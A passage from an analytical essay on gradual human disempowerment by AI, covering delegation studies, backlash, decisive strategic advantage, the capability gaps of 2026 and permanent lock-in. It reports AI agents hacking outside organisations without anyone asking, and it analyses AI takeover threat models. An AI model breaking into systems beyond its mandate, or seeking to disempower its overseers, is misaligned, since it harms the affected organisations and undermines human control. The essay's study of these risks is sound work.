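Milder delegation was more frequent. Sharma and colleagues examined 13,172 conversations, just under 1 per cent of the total, in which users handed over significant personal decisions or actions to a moderate or severe degree. Some asked for word-for-word romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on when to send them. About 270 conversations, or 0.018 per cent of the total, showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, and some users said of messages they had sent that "it wasn't me". The true number is probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice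 may never return to say so.

The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from about June 2025. This may not mean that people in general were delegating more, because users who rate conversations are not typical, and they may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. They may also have had fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about as Claude improved, which would make worrying conversations a larger share of those they rated.

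These results are weak evidence about delegation at work. About 40 per cent of the December conversations concerned software development, and under 1 per cent of those raised moderate or severe concerns, but the study did not measure how much of the programming the AI did or who made the final decisions. It also did not cover the companies, armies and ministries that most concern Kulveit and colleagues. Someone can have accurate beliefs and act on their own values while having no influence over these institutions, so even finding no worrying conversations at all would not have refuted the argument.

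Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. This fits the idea that people could give up control willingly, one convenient decision at a time. A company that trained its AI to earn good ratings might encourage this. But when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, their ratings were well below average, so at least some people notice and object when they have handed over too much.

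## The view that people could take control back

People who notice that they have handed too much control to AI may try to take it back. As long as no single actor dominates the world, nobody could stop everyone else from trying. A gradual loss of control also leaves time to respond, because some people would lose their jobs or their say in government well before others did and would have reason to organise. They would still have votes, property and the legal right to switch machines off, and perhaps AI systems of their own to help them.

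This is the strongest argument that people cannot lose control for good until someone gains a decisive advantage. It requires people to notice the loss, react to it and reverse it. Governments noticed climate change decades ago and have reacted with treaties and subsidies, but they have not stopped it.

### Conflict and backlash

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out people's resistance. He finds only positive feedback in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, meaning that each harm makes the next one worse. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers lobby for laws that let them replace more. Negative feedback would slow the process, for instance if workers who lost their jobs voted for a government that restricted AI. Jedlička thinks it implausible that societies would slide towards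 disaster without reflecting on it or fighting over it.

People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. If the public blames AI for lay-offs, it may turn against AI companies even where bad management was the real cause. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of superintelligence could transform politics before anyone builds it, an upheaval he calls a "social singularity". If enough people believed a forecast of superintelligence, they might then prevent it from coming true.

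His main historical examples come from England, where textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He sees signs of something similar today in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

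Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union has strong protections for workers, which might reduce the harm from job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. Early decisions can determine how a technology develops for a long time, as when Parliament chose a standard width for British railway tracks in 1846. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world, which Kulveit and colleagues tend to assume.

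These examples are good evidence that major technological changes provoke conflict, but weaker evidence that the people who resist will win. Neither English movement kept the machines out for long, even though employers still needed workers and the government still needed human soldiers. Future protesters might not have that leverage.

Some of Jedlička's mechanisms could also make control harder to regain. Early decisions can lock in a bad arrangement as easily as a good one. He expects people whose jobs depend on the AI industry to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend it. People may also grow fond of AI systems, and he cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak. Others may resent being watched and guided by machines and push back, but nobody knows which group would be larger.

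His criticism is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They do ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", partly because of corporate lobbying and because governments with new power over culture could make it harder for citizens to organise. They explain how resistance could fail without establishing that it would.

Jedlička does not claim that an attempt to take back control would succeed either. He warns that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from cases that turned out well. Societies have often corrected their course, but never against something more intelligent than themselves.

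### Whether AIs would have reason to fight

Some sceptics of AI takeover think people would keep a tolerable position because AIs would have no good reason to seize the world by force. They point out that wealth, military strength and business revenue are unequally distributed, but one party rarely holds more than 80 per cent of any of them. They expect AI to be similar, with many competing systems that differ in their training and aims. If these systems became better at acting together, the sceptics think it would happen gradually, so people could see the danger growing and pull back.

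Even a group of AIs that could win a war against people might prefer to trade. Suppose AIs hold 60 of the world's 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 10. The AIs would end up with 90 if they won and nothing if they lost, so war would increase their expected resources only if their chance of winning was above two in three. If they already held 95 units, they would lose resources even by winning, because they would end up with 90. On this reasoning, people become safer as they become weaker, because there is less to take from them.

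Critics reply that the calculation leaves out most of what an AI could gain. An AI that wanted the resources of the wider universe might regard the damage from a war on Earth as trivial. People could also remain a threat after becoming poor, because they could build new AIs with different aims. If AIs expected people to make rapid progress on alignment, the AIs might see their own advantage as temporary and use it quickly. History also has many examples of armed groups taking the property of unarmed ones without much of a war.

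The sceptics also argue that AIs able to coordinate almost perfectly will appear only after people have handed over much of the running of the world, and that more capable successors can deal with them then. Leaving a problem for later is sensible when more knowledge will make it easier, but it is risky if people cannot undo the handover, because by then there may be no solution.

It also matters who the successors are. In the future these sceptics describe, people keep legal rights and perhaps a lot of wealth but become much less powerful than the AIs. Their lives might be pleasant, and there would be no violent takeover, but people would not have taken control back. The argument therefore casts more doubt on conquest than on a permanent loss of control.

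### Assistants that warn their owners

Kulveit and colleagues believe that competition could disempower people even if AI systems did what their owners wanted. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that such systems would also warn owners who were about to lose their power. Only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If alignment had been solved, each of them could have a truthful superintelligent assistant to give that warning.

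They would have selfish reasons to listen, and Davidson thinks they could probably reach an agreement. There would be few of them, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who cheated could expect the others to stop cooperating. He also doesn't see why competition would force them to give their wealth away, since an owner could let an AI invest without supervision and still keep the profits.

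Davidson guesses that all of humanity losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either a few people gaining extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. But his argument applies mainly to the people at the top. Everyone else might depend on a few hundred officials and owners who would have no economic need for them.

In a comment on Davidson's essay, Kulveit doubted that even leaders have as much control as this assumes. He thinks that presidents and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them, and that a government's AI systems would be loyal to the government as an institution. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs duties for medieval kings. Those kings had a lot of say in how to spend the money. The authority still collects taxes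 in the king's name, but he no longer decides how to spend them.

Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. These cases support Davidson's expectation that rulers notice when they are losing power and resist, but they give less support to his conclusion, because both kings lost.

A reader answering on Kulveit's behalf questioned whether ordinary people could live on investments, noting that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. That example has been weaker since Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026. The reader's other point still stands: someone who loses their savings today can still earn wages, but someone living entirely on investments could lose everything at once.

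Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In that scenario, hundreds of people would have to agree. They expect to lose influence over a distant future but not to die, so they feel little urgency. Companies stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer AI that flatters them and because truthful AI makes the companies look bad. Governments could still ask their AIs to negotiate, but each country's AI would need to inspect the other's code and training data before trusting it. Neither country would let a foreign AI do this without inspecting that AI first.

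He found this story more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. Companies have to make AI truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Their employees would also want truthful AI for themselves. But users gave high ratings to potentially disempowering conversations with Claude, which suggests that people do want flattery.

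Davidson also argues that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them. The value of waiting depends on whether later attempts to regain control are as likely to succeed as early ones. If people make three independent attempts, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 87.5 per cent, and more attempts would bring it close to certainty. If growing dependence on AI instead halves the chance each time, from 50 per cent to 25 and then 12.5, the probability is about 67 per cent after three attempts and never rises above about 71 per cent, however many more they make.

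### Noticing, reacting and succeeding in 2026

Hacking incidents in 2026 gave an early indication that people do notice when AI systems do things nobody asked for, but often late. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. Anthropic discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations when it reviewed 141,000 test runs. Google reported in September, only after a newspaper asked about it, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

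A slow decline in people's influence over companies and ministries would probably be harder to notice than a break-in, because it may leave neither a victim nor a record of what happened.

The reaction was much stronger than one would expect if humanity were in passive decline. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development if necessary (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). In September, OpenAI halted the release of a new model after its own researchers raised concerns.

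The same month, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. This is the kind of negative feedback that Jedlička says the gradual scenarios lack. However, he expected a backlash against AI companies and researchers, and here many of them were leading it.

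Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

The clearest result so far came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

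A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, six weeks of progress equals about twelve weeks at the previous year's pace. The delay therefore holds back more progress than it would have in 2025, though it does not slow Anthropic's rivals. The same acceleration also gives people less time to prepare for what comes next.

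Kulveit and colleagues would expect a company that held back alone to suffer. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. They had been trading for less than two weeks, and one day's price does not show what investors were thinking, but investors did not obviously punish a short delay. They could punish a long one if customers moved to a better model.

The employees' letter says competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Some people building AI seem to feel trapped by this pressure. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who told a reporter that some of them want an outside force to stop them but feel unable to stop on their own. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the whole industry needed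 slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

Verification is difficult. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article, compares the problem to verifying limits on nuclear testing. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It did not ban underground tests, which they could not detect. From outside, a data centre training a more powerful AI looks just like one answering everyday questions. Inspectors inside the companies could help, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit independent evaluators, but this does not let either country see what the other is doing.

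The same article describes a model, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two rivals. In one version, the leader pauses while the other side sprints to catch up. This ends when the trailing side becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. The model also suggests that an agreement makes sense under fewer conditions when each side thinks the winner would gain more. If so, governments that believe the race will give someone a decisive advantage will find it harder to cooperate, even if nobody ever gains one.

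People also need enough time. Jedlička says his mechanisms may take years or decades to work. The Reformation began more than sixty years after printing arrived in Europe. In 2026, Anthropic's delay came less than five months after the Hugging Face breach, but a delay by one company is a much smaller change. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity could pass a point of no return in 2027. He reports that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. On that schedule, even a large public backlash could come too late.

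## Whether any one actor is likely to get far enough ahead

People would have less time to respond if one developer could get far ahead of all its rivals. If such a lead is likely, preventing it would remove much of the danger. Otherwise, most of the danger must come from elsewhere, such as several AI systems together overpowering people or people slowly losing influence. Bostrom's argument for a single winner depended on one project going through a very fast takeoff more or less alone. If many projects sped up together, it is harder to say whether any of them could get far enough ahead.

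### A short lead when everything moves fast

Christiano expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. People who agreed with him often concluded that nobody would gain a decisive advantage, because other projects would always be close behind and could combine against the leader. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast but not this conclusion. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI or AI project would still gain the ability to take over the world.

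He first argued from military history that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of beating the world of around 1910. If a 30-year lead was decisive then, a three-year lead should be decisive when technology moves 10 times as fast, and a 0.3-year lead (less than four months) when it moves 100 times as fast.

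The comparison overstates the leader's advantage, because Germany's technology in 1939 was ahead of 1910 technology in everything from engines to radios, whereas an AI company would at first be ahead only in software. One of Kokotajlo's readers pointed out that a software lead becomes a strategic threat only once it produces something other than software.

Sceptics told Kokotajlo that to get far enough ahead for a decisive strategic advantage, a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered that it would only have to keep its discoveries secret. Suppose the leading project makes 100 discoveries a year and hides them, its closest rival makes and hides 50, and everyone else publishes 900. Both projects can use the 900 published discoveries, so the leader's advantage over its rival grows by 50 discoveries a year, even though it makes less than a tenth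 of the total.

He thought leaks, spying and the pressure to sell products would speed up much less than research would. England failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but it was trying to guard an entire economy for decades, while an AI company would have to guard one project for a few years. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Secrecy would be harder with AI than that example suggests, because Soviet engineers had to build reactors and produce plutonium even with stolen designs, while a thief who copies an AI model has the finished product.

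Kokotajlo also doubted that the projects behind the leader could pool their research, because he thought AI progress depended on a few gifted people talking face to face. This is less convincing now that AI agents do much of the work and companies could share them. He argued more convincingly that a coalition that pooled everything would in effect be another project, which might gain a decisive advantage itself.

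### Leads in ideas and leads in time

A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, a mistake he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A project that is 300 ideas ahead has a three-year lead if its rival gains 100 ideas a year. If the rival speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give the project a lead of only 0.3 years.

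Kokotajlo's original argument assumed that a project with a three-year lead could keep roughly that lead while everyone sped up tenfold. But when progress rises from 100 ideas a year to 1,000, a three-year lead takes 3,000 ideas, the same number that a 30-year lead took at the old speed. The lead needed for a decisive advantage is therefore as large in ideas as before, and a project with 300 secrets needs ten times as many. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through the acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

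How hard it is for one actor to get far ahead depends on where the leader's progress comes from. Kokotajlo compared two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. Published research is like a strong wind behind both cars. If most of the acceleration comes from that wind, the distance grows only a little, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

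Using the earlier figures, suppose the leader starts 300 ideas ahead. For three years, both projects use 900 public ideas a year, while the leader adds 100 of its own and the rival adds 50. The leader is then 450 ideas ahead, but the rival is gaining 950 a year and could reach the leader's position at that point in less than six months. If both projects had instead reached 1,000 ideas a year entirely through their own secret work, with the rival following the same path three years behind, the gap would have grown to 3,000.

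Kokotajlo accepted that his original argument had failed and that widely shared progress works strongly against a decisive lead, but he still thought such a lead was possible. He thought a single company would probably gain one if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also expected a decisive advantage to be more likely this time than in earlier technological revolutions, because spying might not keep pace with research. One reader added that each field tends to advance in a burst while the easy discoveries last. A project might therefore gain an overwhelming lead in one important capability while staying level with its rivals in the others.

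### A company or a country

In the same exchange, Christiano conceded that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually "be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. He did not think the same of smaller bodies such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company might capture a state instead of fighting it. He usually imagined that AIs the company had built or bought would already have taken over the company.

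But capturing a government would give the company only that government's strength. To dominate the world, the company would still need that country to be far ahead of the others, so Kokotajlo's answer depends on the gap between countries, especially the United States and China.

According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimated that K3 had cut the overall gap to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine. Even a year's lead in AI would not by itself give a country the weapons to disarm a nuclear power.

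### A rival that is only slightly weaker

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether being first would be enough to gain a decisive advantage. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level of capability, an AI can defeat any weaker AI, even one only a level below it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive advantage may instead require a wide gap. For example, a level 30 AI might give its owner control over countries with level 15 AI, but not over a country with level 29 AI.

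One reason to doubt that any one actor will get far enough ahead is that wars require equipment. If military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, then a slightly better AI does not help much until factories have built what it designs, and robotics has advanced slowly. An AI that found a way to disable an enemy's nuclear weapons would change this, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that finding one would require a very large lead.

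Countries that fall behind can also try to catch up by training their own models on answers from the leader's models, a technique called distillation, or by stealing the leader's model. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would keep out the best-funded state hackers. If theft failed, a frightened government might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive, since AI could also help the leader defend itself.

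They also consider the objection that AI might improve itself so quickly that a small lead would become a huge one. They reply that this would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to count on winning the race, but it doesn't make a decisive advantage less likely, because the escaped AI might hold it.

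### The gaps in late 2026

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, he looked for the date when a closed model first scored at least as well as each open model on a fixed set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when K3.1 Pro came out. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so any single figure depends partly on the date of measurement.

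The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. The leading closed developers are even closer to one another. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used ranking, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* said the top position had "changed hands again".

How far such a lag puts a follower behind in capability depends on how fast models are improving. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) track models' *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. They tested mostly software tasks and found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a three-month lag is 0.83 of a doubling (3 ÷ 3.6), so the leader's time horizon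 is about 1.8 times the follower's (2^0.83). If the leader completes 27-hour tasks half the time, the follower does the same with tasks of about 15 hours.

The same lag can stand for very different gaps in capability, depending on the speed of progress:

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 8 times |
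| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times | about 4,100 times |

In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind, a smaller gap than earlier Chinese models had, but added that "the months are denser now".

The factor of 1.8 does not depend much on the details of the measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, which would keep the factor between about 1.7 and 1.9. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but an error that affected both models equally would leave their ratio unchanged. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla fitted its own curves to METR's data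 and got a longer lag of 4.4 months and a longer doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which together give almost the same factor.

It is less clear that the factor of 1.8 applies to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI lengthened far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. OpenAI's own figures, in *Research acceleration*, are slightly less discouraging. In October, agents completed an estimated 35 per cent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In March, they had completed 23 per cent of tasks half as long. The task length they could manage at a similar success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, whereas METR's trend implied that it would almost quadruple. If progress on real work is slower than on tests, a three-month lag corresponds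 to a factor of less than 1.8.

Kokotajlo once thought that a lead of 0.3 years, about the same as a lag of three or four months, could be decisive in a world where technology as a whole was advancing 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. Today's factories and armies are changing nowhere near that fast. A rival whose AI can handle tasks more than half as long as the leader's also seems much closer to level 29 than to level 15. If the gaps stayed this small, a single actor would be unlikely to gain a decisive advantage, and most of the danger would come from AI systems acting together or from people giving up control bit by bit.

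### What public models leave out

These comparisons may understate how far ahead the leader is. Public tests make followers look better than they are, partly because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of test questions and found open models four to six months behind on the public sets, but eight to ten months behind on the secret ones.

Companies also have models they have not released. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, saw scores for three models that were better than any available to the public. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Suppose a leader's best secret model is three months ahead of its best public one, and a follower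 releases every model immediately. A public gap of three months would then be a real gap of six, and the factor would be 3.2 instead of 1.8. If both companies hold models back, the public gap could be larger or smaller than the real one.

Two projects with equally good models also differ in power if one can run many more copies. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips, so many people who download the model cannot run it. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth.

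Secrecy might also slow the followers. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 owes part of its ability to distillation from Claude, which would have been much harder if Anthropic had kept Claude to itself. But Anthropic earns its money by selling access to Claude. Kokotajlo assumed in 2019 that a leading project could live on investors' money for about five years while hiding its discoveries. That would be hard for a company with today's computing bills.

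### If AI does the research

Automated research could make a lead last longer by making the leader less dependent on what others publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed roughly 80 per cent of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Whatever Anthropic's motive, this is the hoarding of ideas that Kokotajlo described.

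Suppose AI research then cut the doubling time from 3.6 months to one month. If each company made nearly all its progress with its own AI, a three-month lead could stay at three months, which would raise the leader's time horizon from 1.8 to 8 times its rival's. If most progress still came from shared discoveries, the leader's time horizon might stay at 1.8 times its rival's, which would shrink the lead to about 25 days.

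It is too early to tell which of these is closer to the truth. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. OpenAI, like Anthropic, is also using AI this way. Its agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours between March and October, from 23 to 46 per cent, although people still play a central part in the work. If several companies automate their research at about the same time, each will speed up without necessarily getting far ahead of the others.

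A small difference in timing could still matter a lot. Each better model helps build the next one sooner, so the company that automates its research first would speed up while its rivals were still working at the old pace. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within the next year. Many of the discoveries could stay inside one company, and a rival that stole a model would have to keep stealing newer ones to stay close.

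Outsiders might not notice such a lead developing. If the leading company stopped releasing its best models, its rivals would catch up with its last released model, and public rankings would show the gap closing while the real gap grew.

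## What would make the loss permanent

Even if no developer gets far enough ahead to dominate the world, people could still lose control to several AI systems together, or hand it over gradually. Such a loss is less obviously permanent. A conqueror can use its power to stop people from taking control back. Without one, nobody can prevent change across the whole world, and circumstances might eventually change in people's favour.

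### Why rivals might keep the future open

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill asks what could lock in the course of civilisation for a very long time. Civilisation has changed constantly so far, but that doesn't mean it always will. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove the causes of this change. Rulers die, and their successors often want something else. Rebels, new technologies and foreign enemies bring down others.

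MacAskill draws on *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), in which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how a government could make a constitution last indefinitely. The government would train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, and build police and military robots that obeyed it. It would store copies of the AI in several places, so that no single disaster could destroy them all. As newer versions learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still had the same aims. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving the question to judges.

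This would protect a government from death, disloyal successors and rebellion, but not from a stronger foreign rival. MacAskill says competition between countries and ideologies is one reason societies change, and that a global concentration of power might end that competition. It might seem to follow that only a singleton can lock in the future, since rivals have to keep changing to avoid being overtaken. On this view, if AI systems ran the world but kept displacing one another, people would only have to wait for a chance to regain control.

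MacAskill allows for exceptions. If defence became much easier than attack, even weak powers could keep what they had, and the balance of power might never change. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until someone invented a way past them, but no one could do so once nothing important was left to invent. Two rivals could also sign a treaty that AI would enforce indefinitely, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it.

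Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists easy defence among the conditions that would let people choose their own future, because a country that nobody can conquer does not have to copy its rivals. If defence became easy while people still governed some countries, they could go on governing them, but it would protect the AI systems instead if they had already taken charge everywhere.

### Change that never leads back

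Even if rivals keep the world changing, humanity's loss of control may be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in when its long-run outcome, previously uncertain, becomes much less so. Other features can remain uncertain. For example, Britain has changed its governing party many times since 1900, but nobody expects the next change to restore absolute monarchy.

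The following three-state model, with invented numbers, applies this to AI. In one state, people are in control. In the other two, rival blocs run by AI share the world, and either bloc A or bloc B is stronger. The stronger bloc is never strong enough to eliminate its rival, so neither has a decisive advantage. Each row starts from one state and shows how likely each state is a year later.

| State this year | People in control next year | Bloc A ahead next year | Bloc B ahead next year |
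|---|---|---|---|
| **People in control** | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| **Bloc A ahead** | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| **Bloc B ahead** | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Once people have lost control in the model, the lead passes between the two blocs about ten times a century. Borders, policies and alliances might all change with it. The loss is still permanent because the model has no transition from either bloc back to human control.

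People can be kept out of power worldwide without a global enforcer, because each bloc only has to exclude them in its own territory. A bloc that conquers land from its rival has no reason to give it to people.

Something similar happened with farming, which Assadi thinks spread through competition without anyone choosing it. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. But early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease, so most people would probably not have chosen the change. Over the next several thousand years, many farming kingdoms and empires fell, but other farmers usually took their land, so the world did not go back to hunting and gathering even though there was no singleton to prevent it.

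Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could prevent it, as could easy defence and strong cooperation between states. This reverses the argument about singletons, because here the lack of a central power is what traps people in such a future.

But industry eventually replaced farming as most people's way of life, though people did not return to foraging. Assadi suggests that competition might hold a set of practices in place indefinitely if technology stopped advancing. Until then, an arrangement held in place by competition could last for thousands of years and still end.

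### Long-lasting or permanent

A sceptic can reasonably reject the two zeros in the model. Suppose that when the leading bloc loses its lead, people regain control one time in ten, perhaps because a rival bloc needed human help and had to share power in return. Since the leading bloc loses its lead in one year out of ten, people would have a 1 per cent chance of regaining control each year. They would wait 100 years on average, and their chance of succeeding within 50 years would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent.

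| Chance of return each year | Average wait | Chance within 50 years | Chance within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 0 | no return | 0 | 0 |

People who survived long enough would eventually regain control if their yearly chance of doing so stayed fixed at any level above zero. At 1 per cent a year, the loss would be terrible for those who lived through it but not irrecoverable, because they would have a realistic chance, 39 per cent, of regaining control within 50 years. At 0.01 per cent a year, nobody alive at the time could reasonably expect to see the loss end.

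Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly speak of permanent disempowerment only if people have lost their influence over civilisation's long-term course and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Depending on AI, or delegating decisions to it for a time, does not meet this definition, because people may still be able to replace the systems or change the arrangement.

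A long-lasting loss of control can become permanent before people reverse it. They might die out, or one of the blocs might still gain a decisive advantage and make its rule permanent. If there is a 4 per cent chance of such an event each year and a 1 per cent chance each year that people regain control, they regain it first in only one case out of five.

The chance that people regain control in any given year might also shrink. If it starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth every year, to 0.9 per cent and then 0.81, the chance that they ever regain control is about 9.5 per cent.

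MacAskill describes a similar process from the rulers' side, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is secure for only ten years might use that time to secure its rule for the next twenty, and then use those twenty years to secure another forty. Its leaders would never need a plan for ruling forever. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone had the technology to lock in the future. MacAskill's example is a single government, but each of two rival blocs could secure its rule over the people in its own territory in the same way.

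### Dependence, skills and bargaining power

Whether the chance of return would be nearer to 1 per cent or to zero depends partly on how hard it is to stop relying on AI. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models how a cost-minimising organisation would divide work between people and AI. Once AI does a job more cheaply than a person, even allowing for the risk of mistakes, the organisation never gives the job back unless something changes, such as people becoming more skilled or AI becoming riskier. If a person costs £100,000 a year and the AI costs £40,000, a new rule that added more than £60,000 a year to the cost of the AI would bring the person back.

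That makes dependence look easy to reverse, but the model assumes that switching takes almost no resources. A country whose power grid ran on AI would need trained staff and new control rooms before it could safely turn the AI off. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that turning AI off will keep getting more harmful as more livelihoods come to depend on it. But people could regain control without giving up AI, by replacing the systems that ignored them with ones that obeyed, if they could still build and install such replacements.

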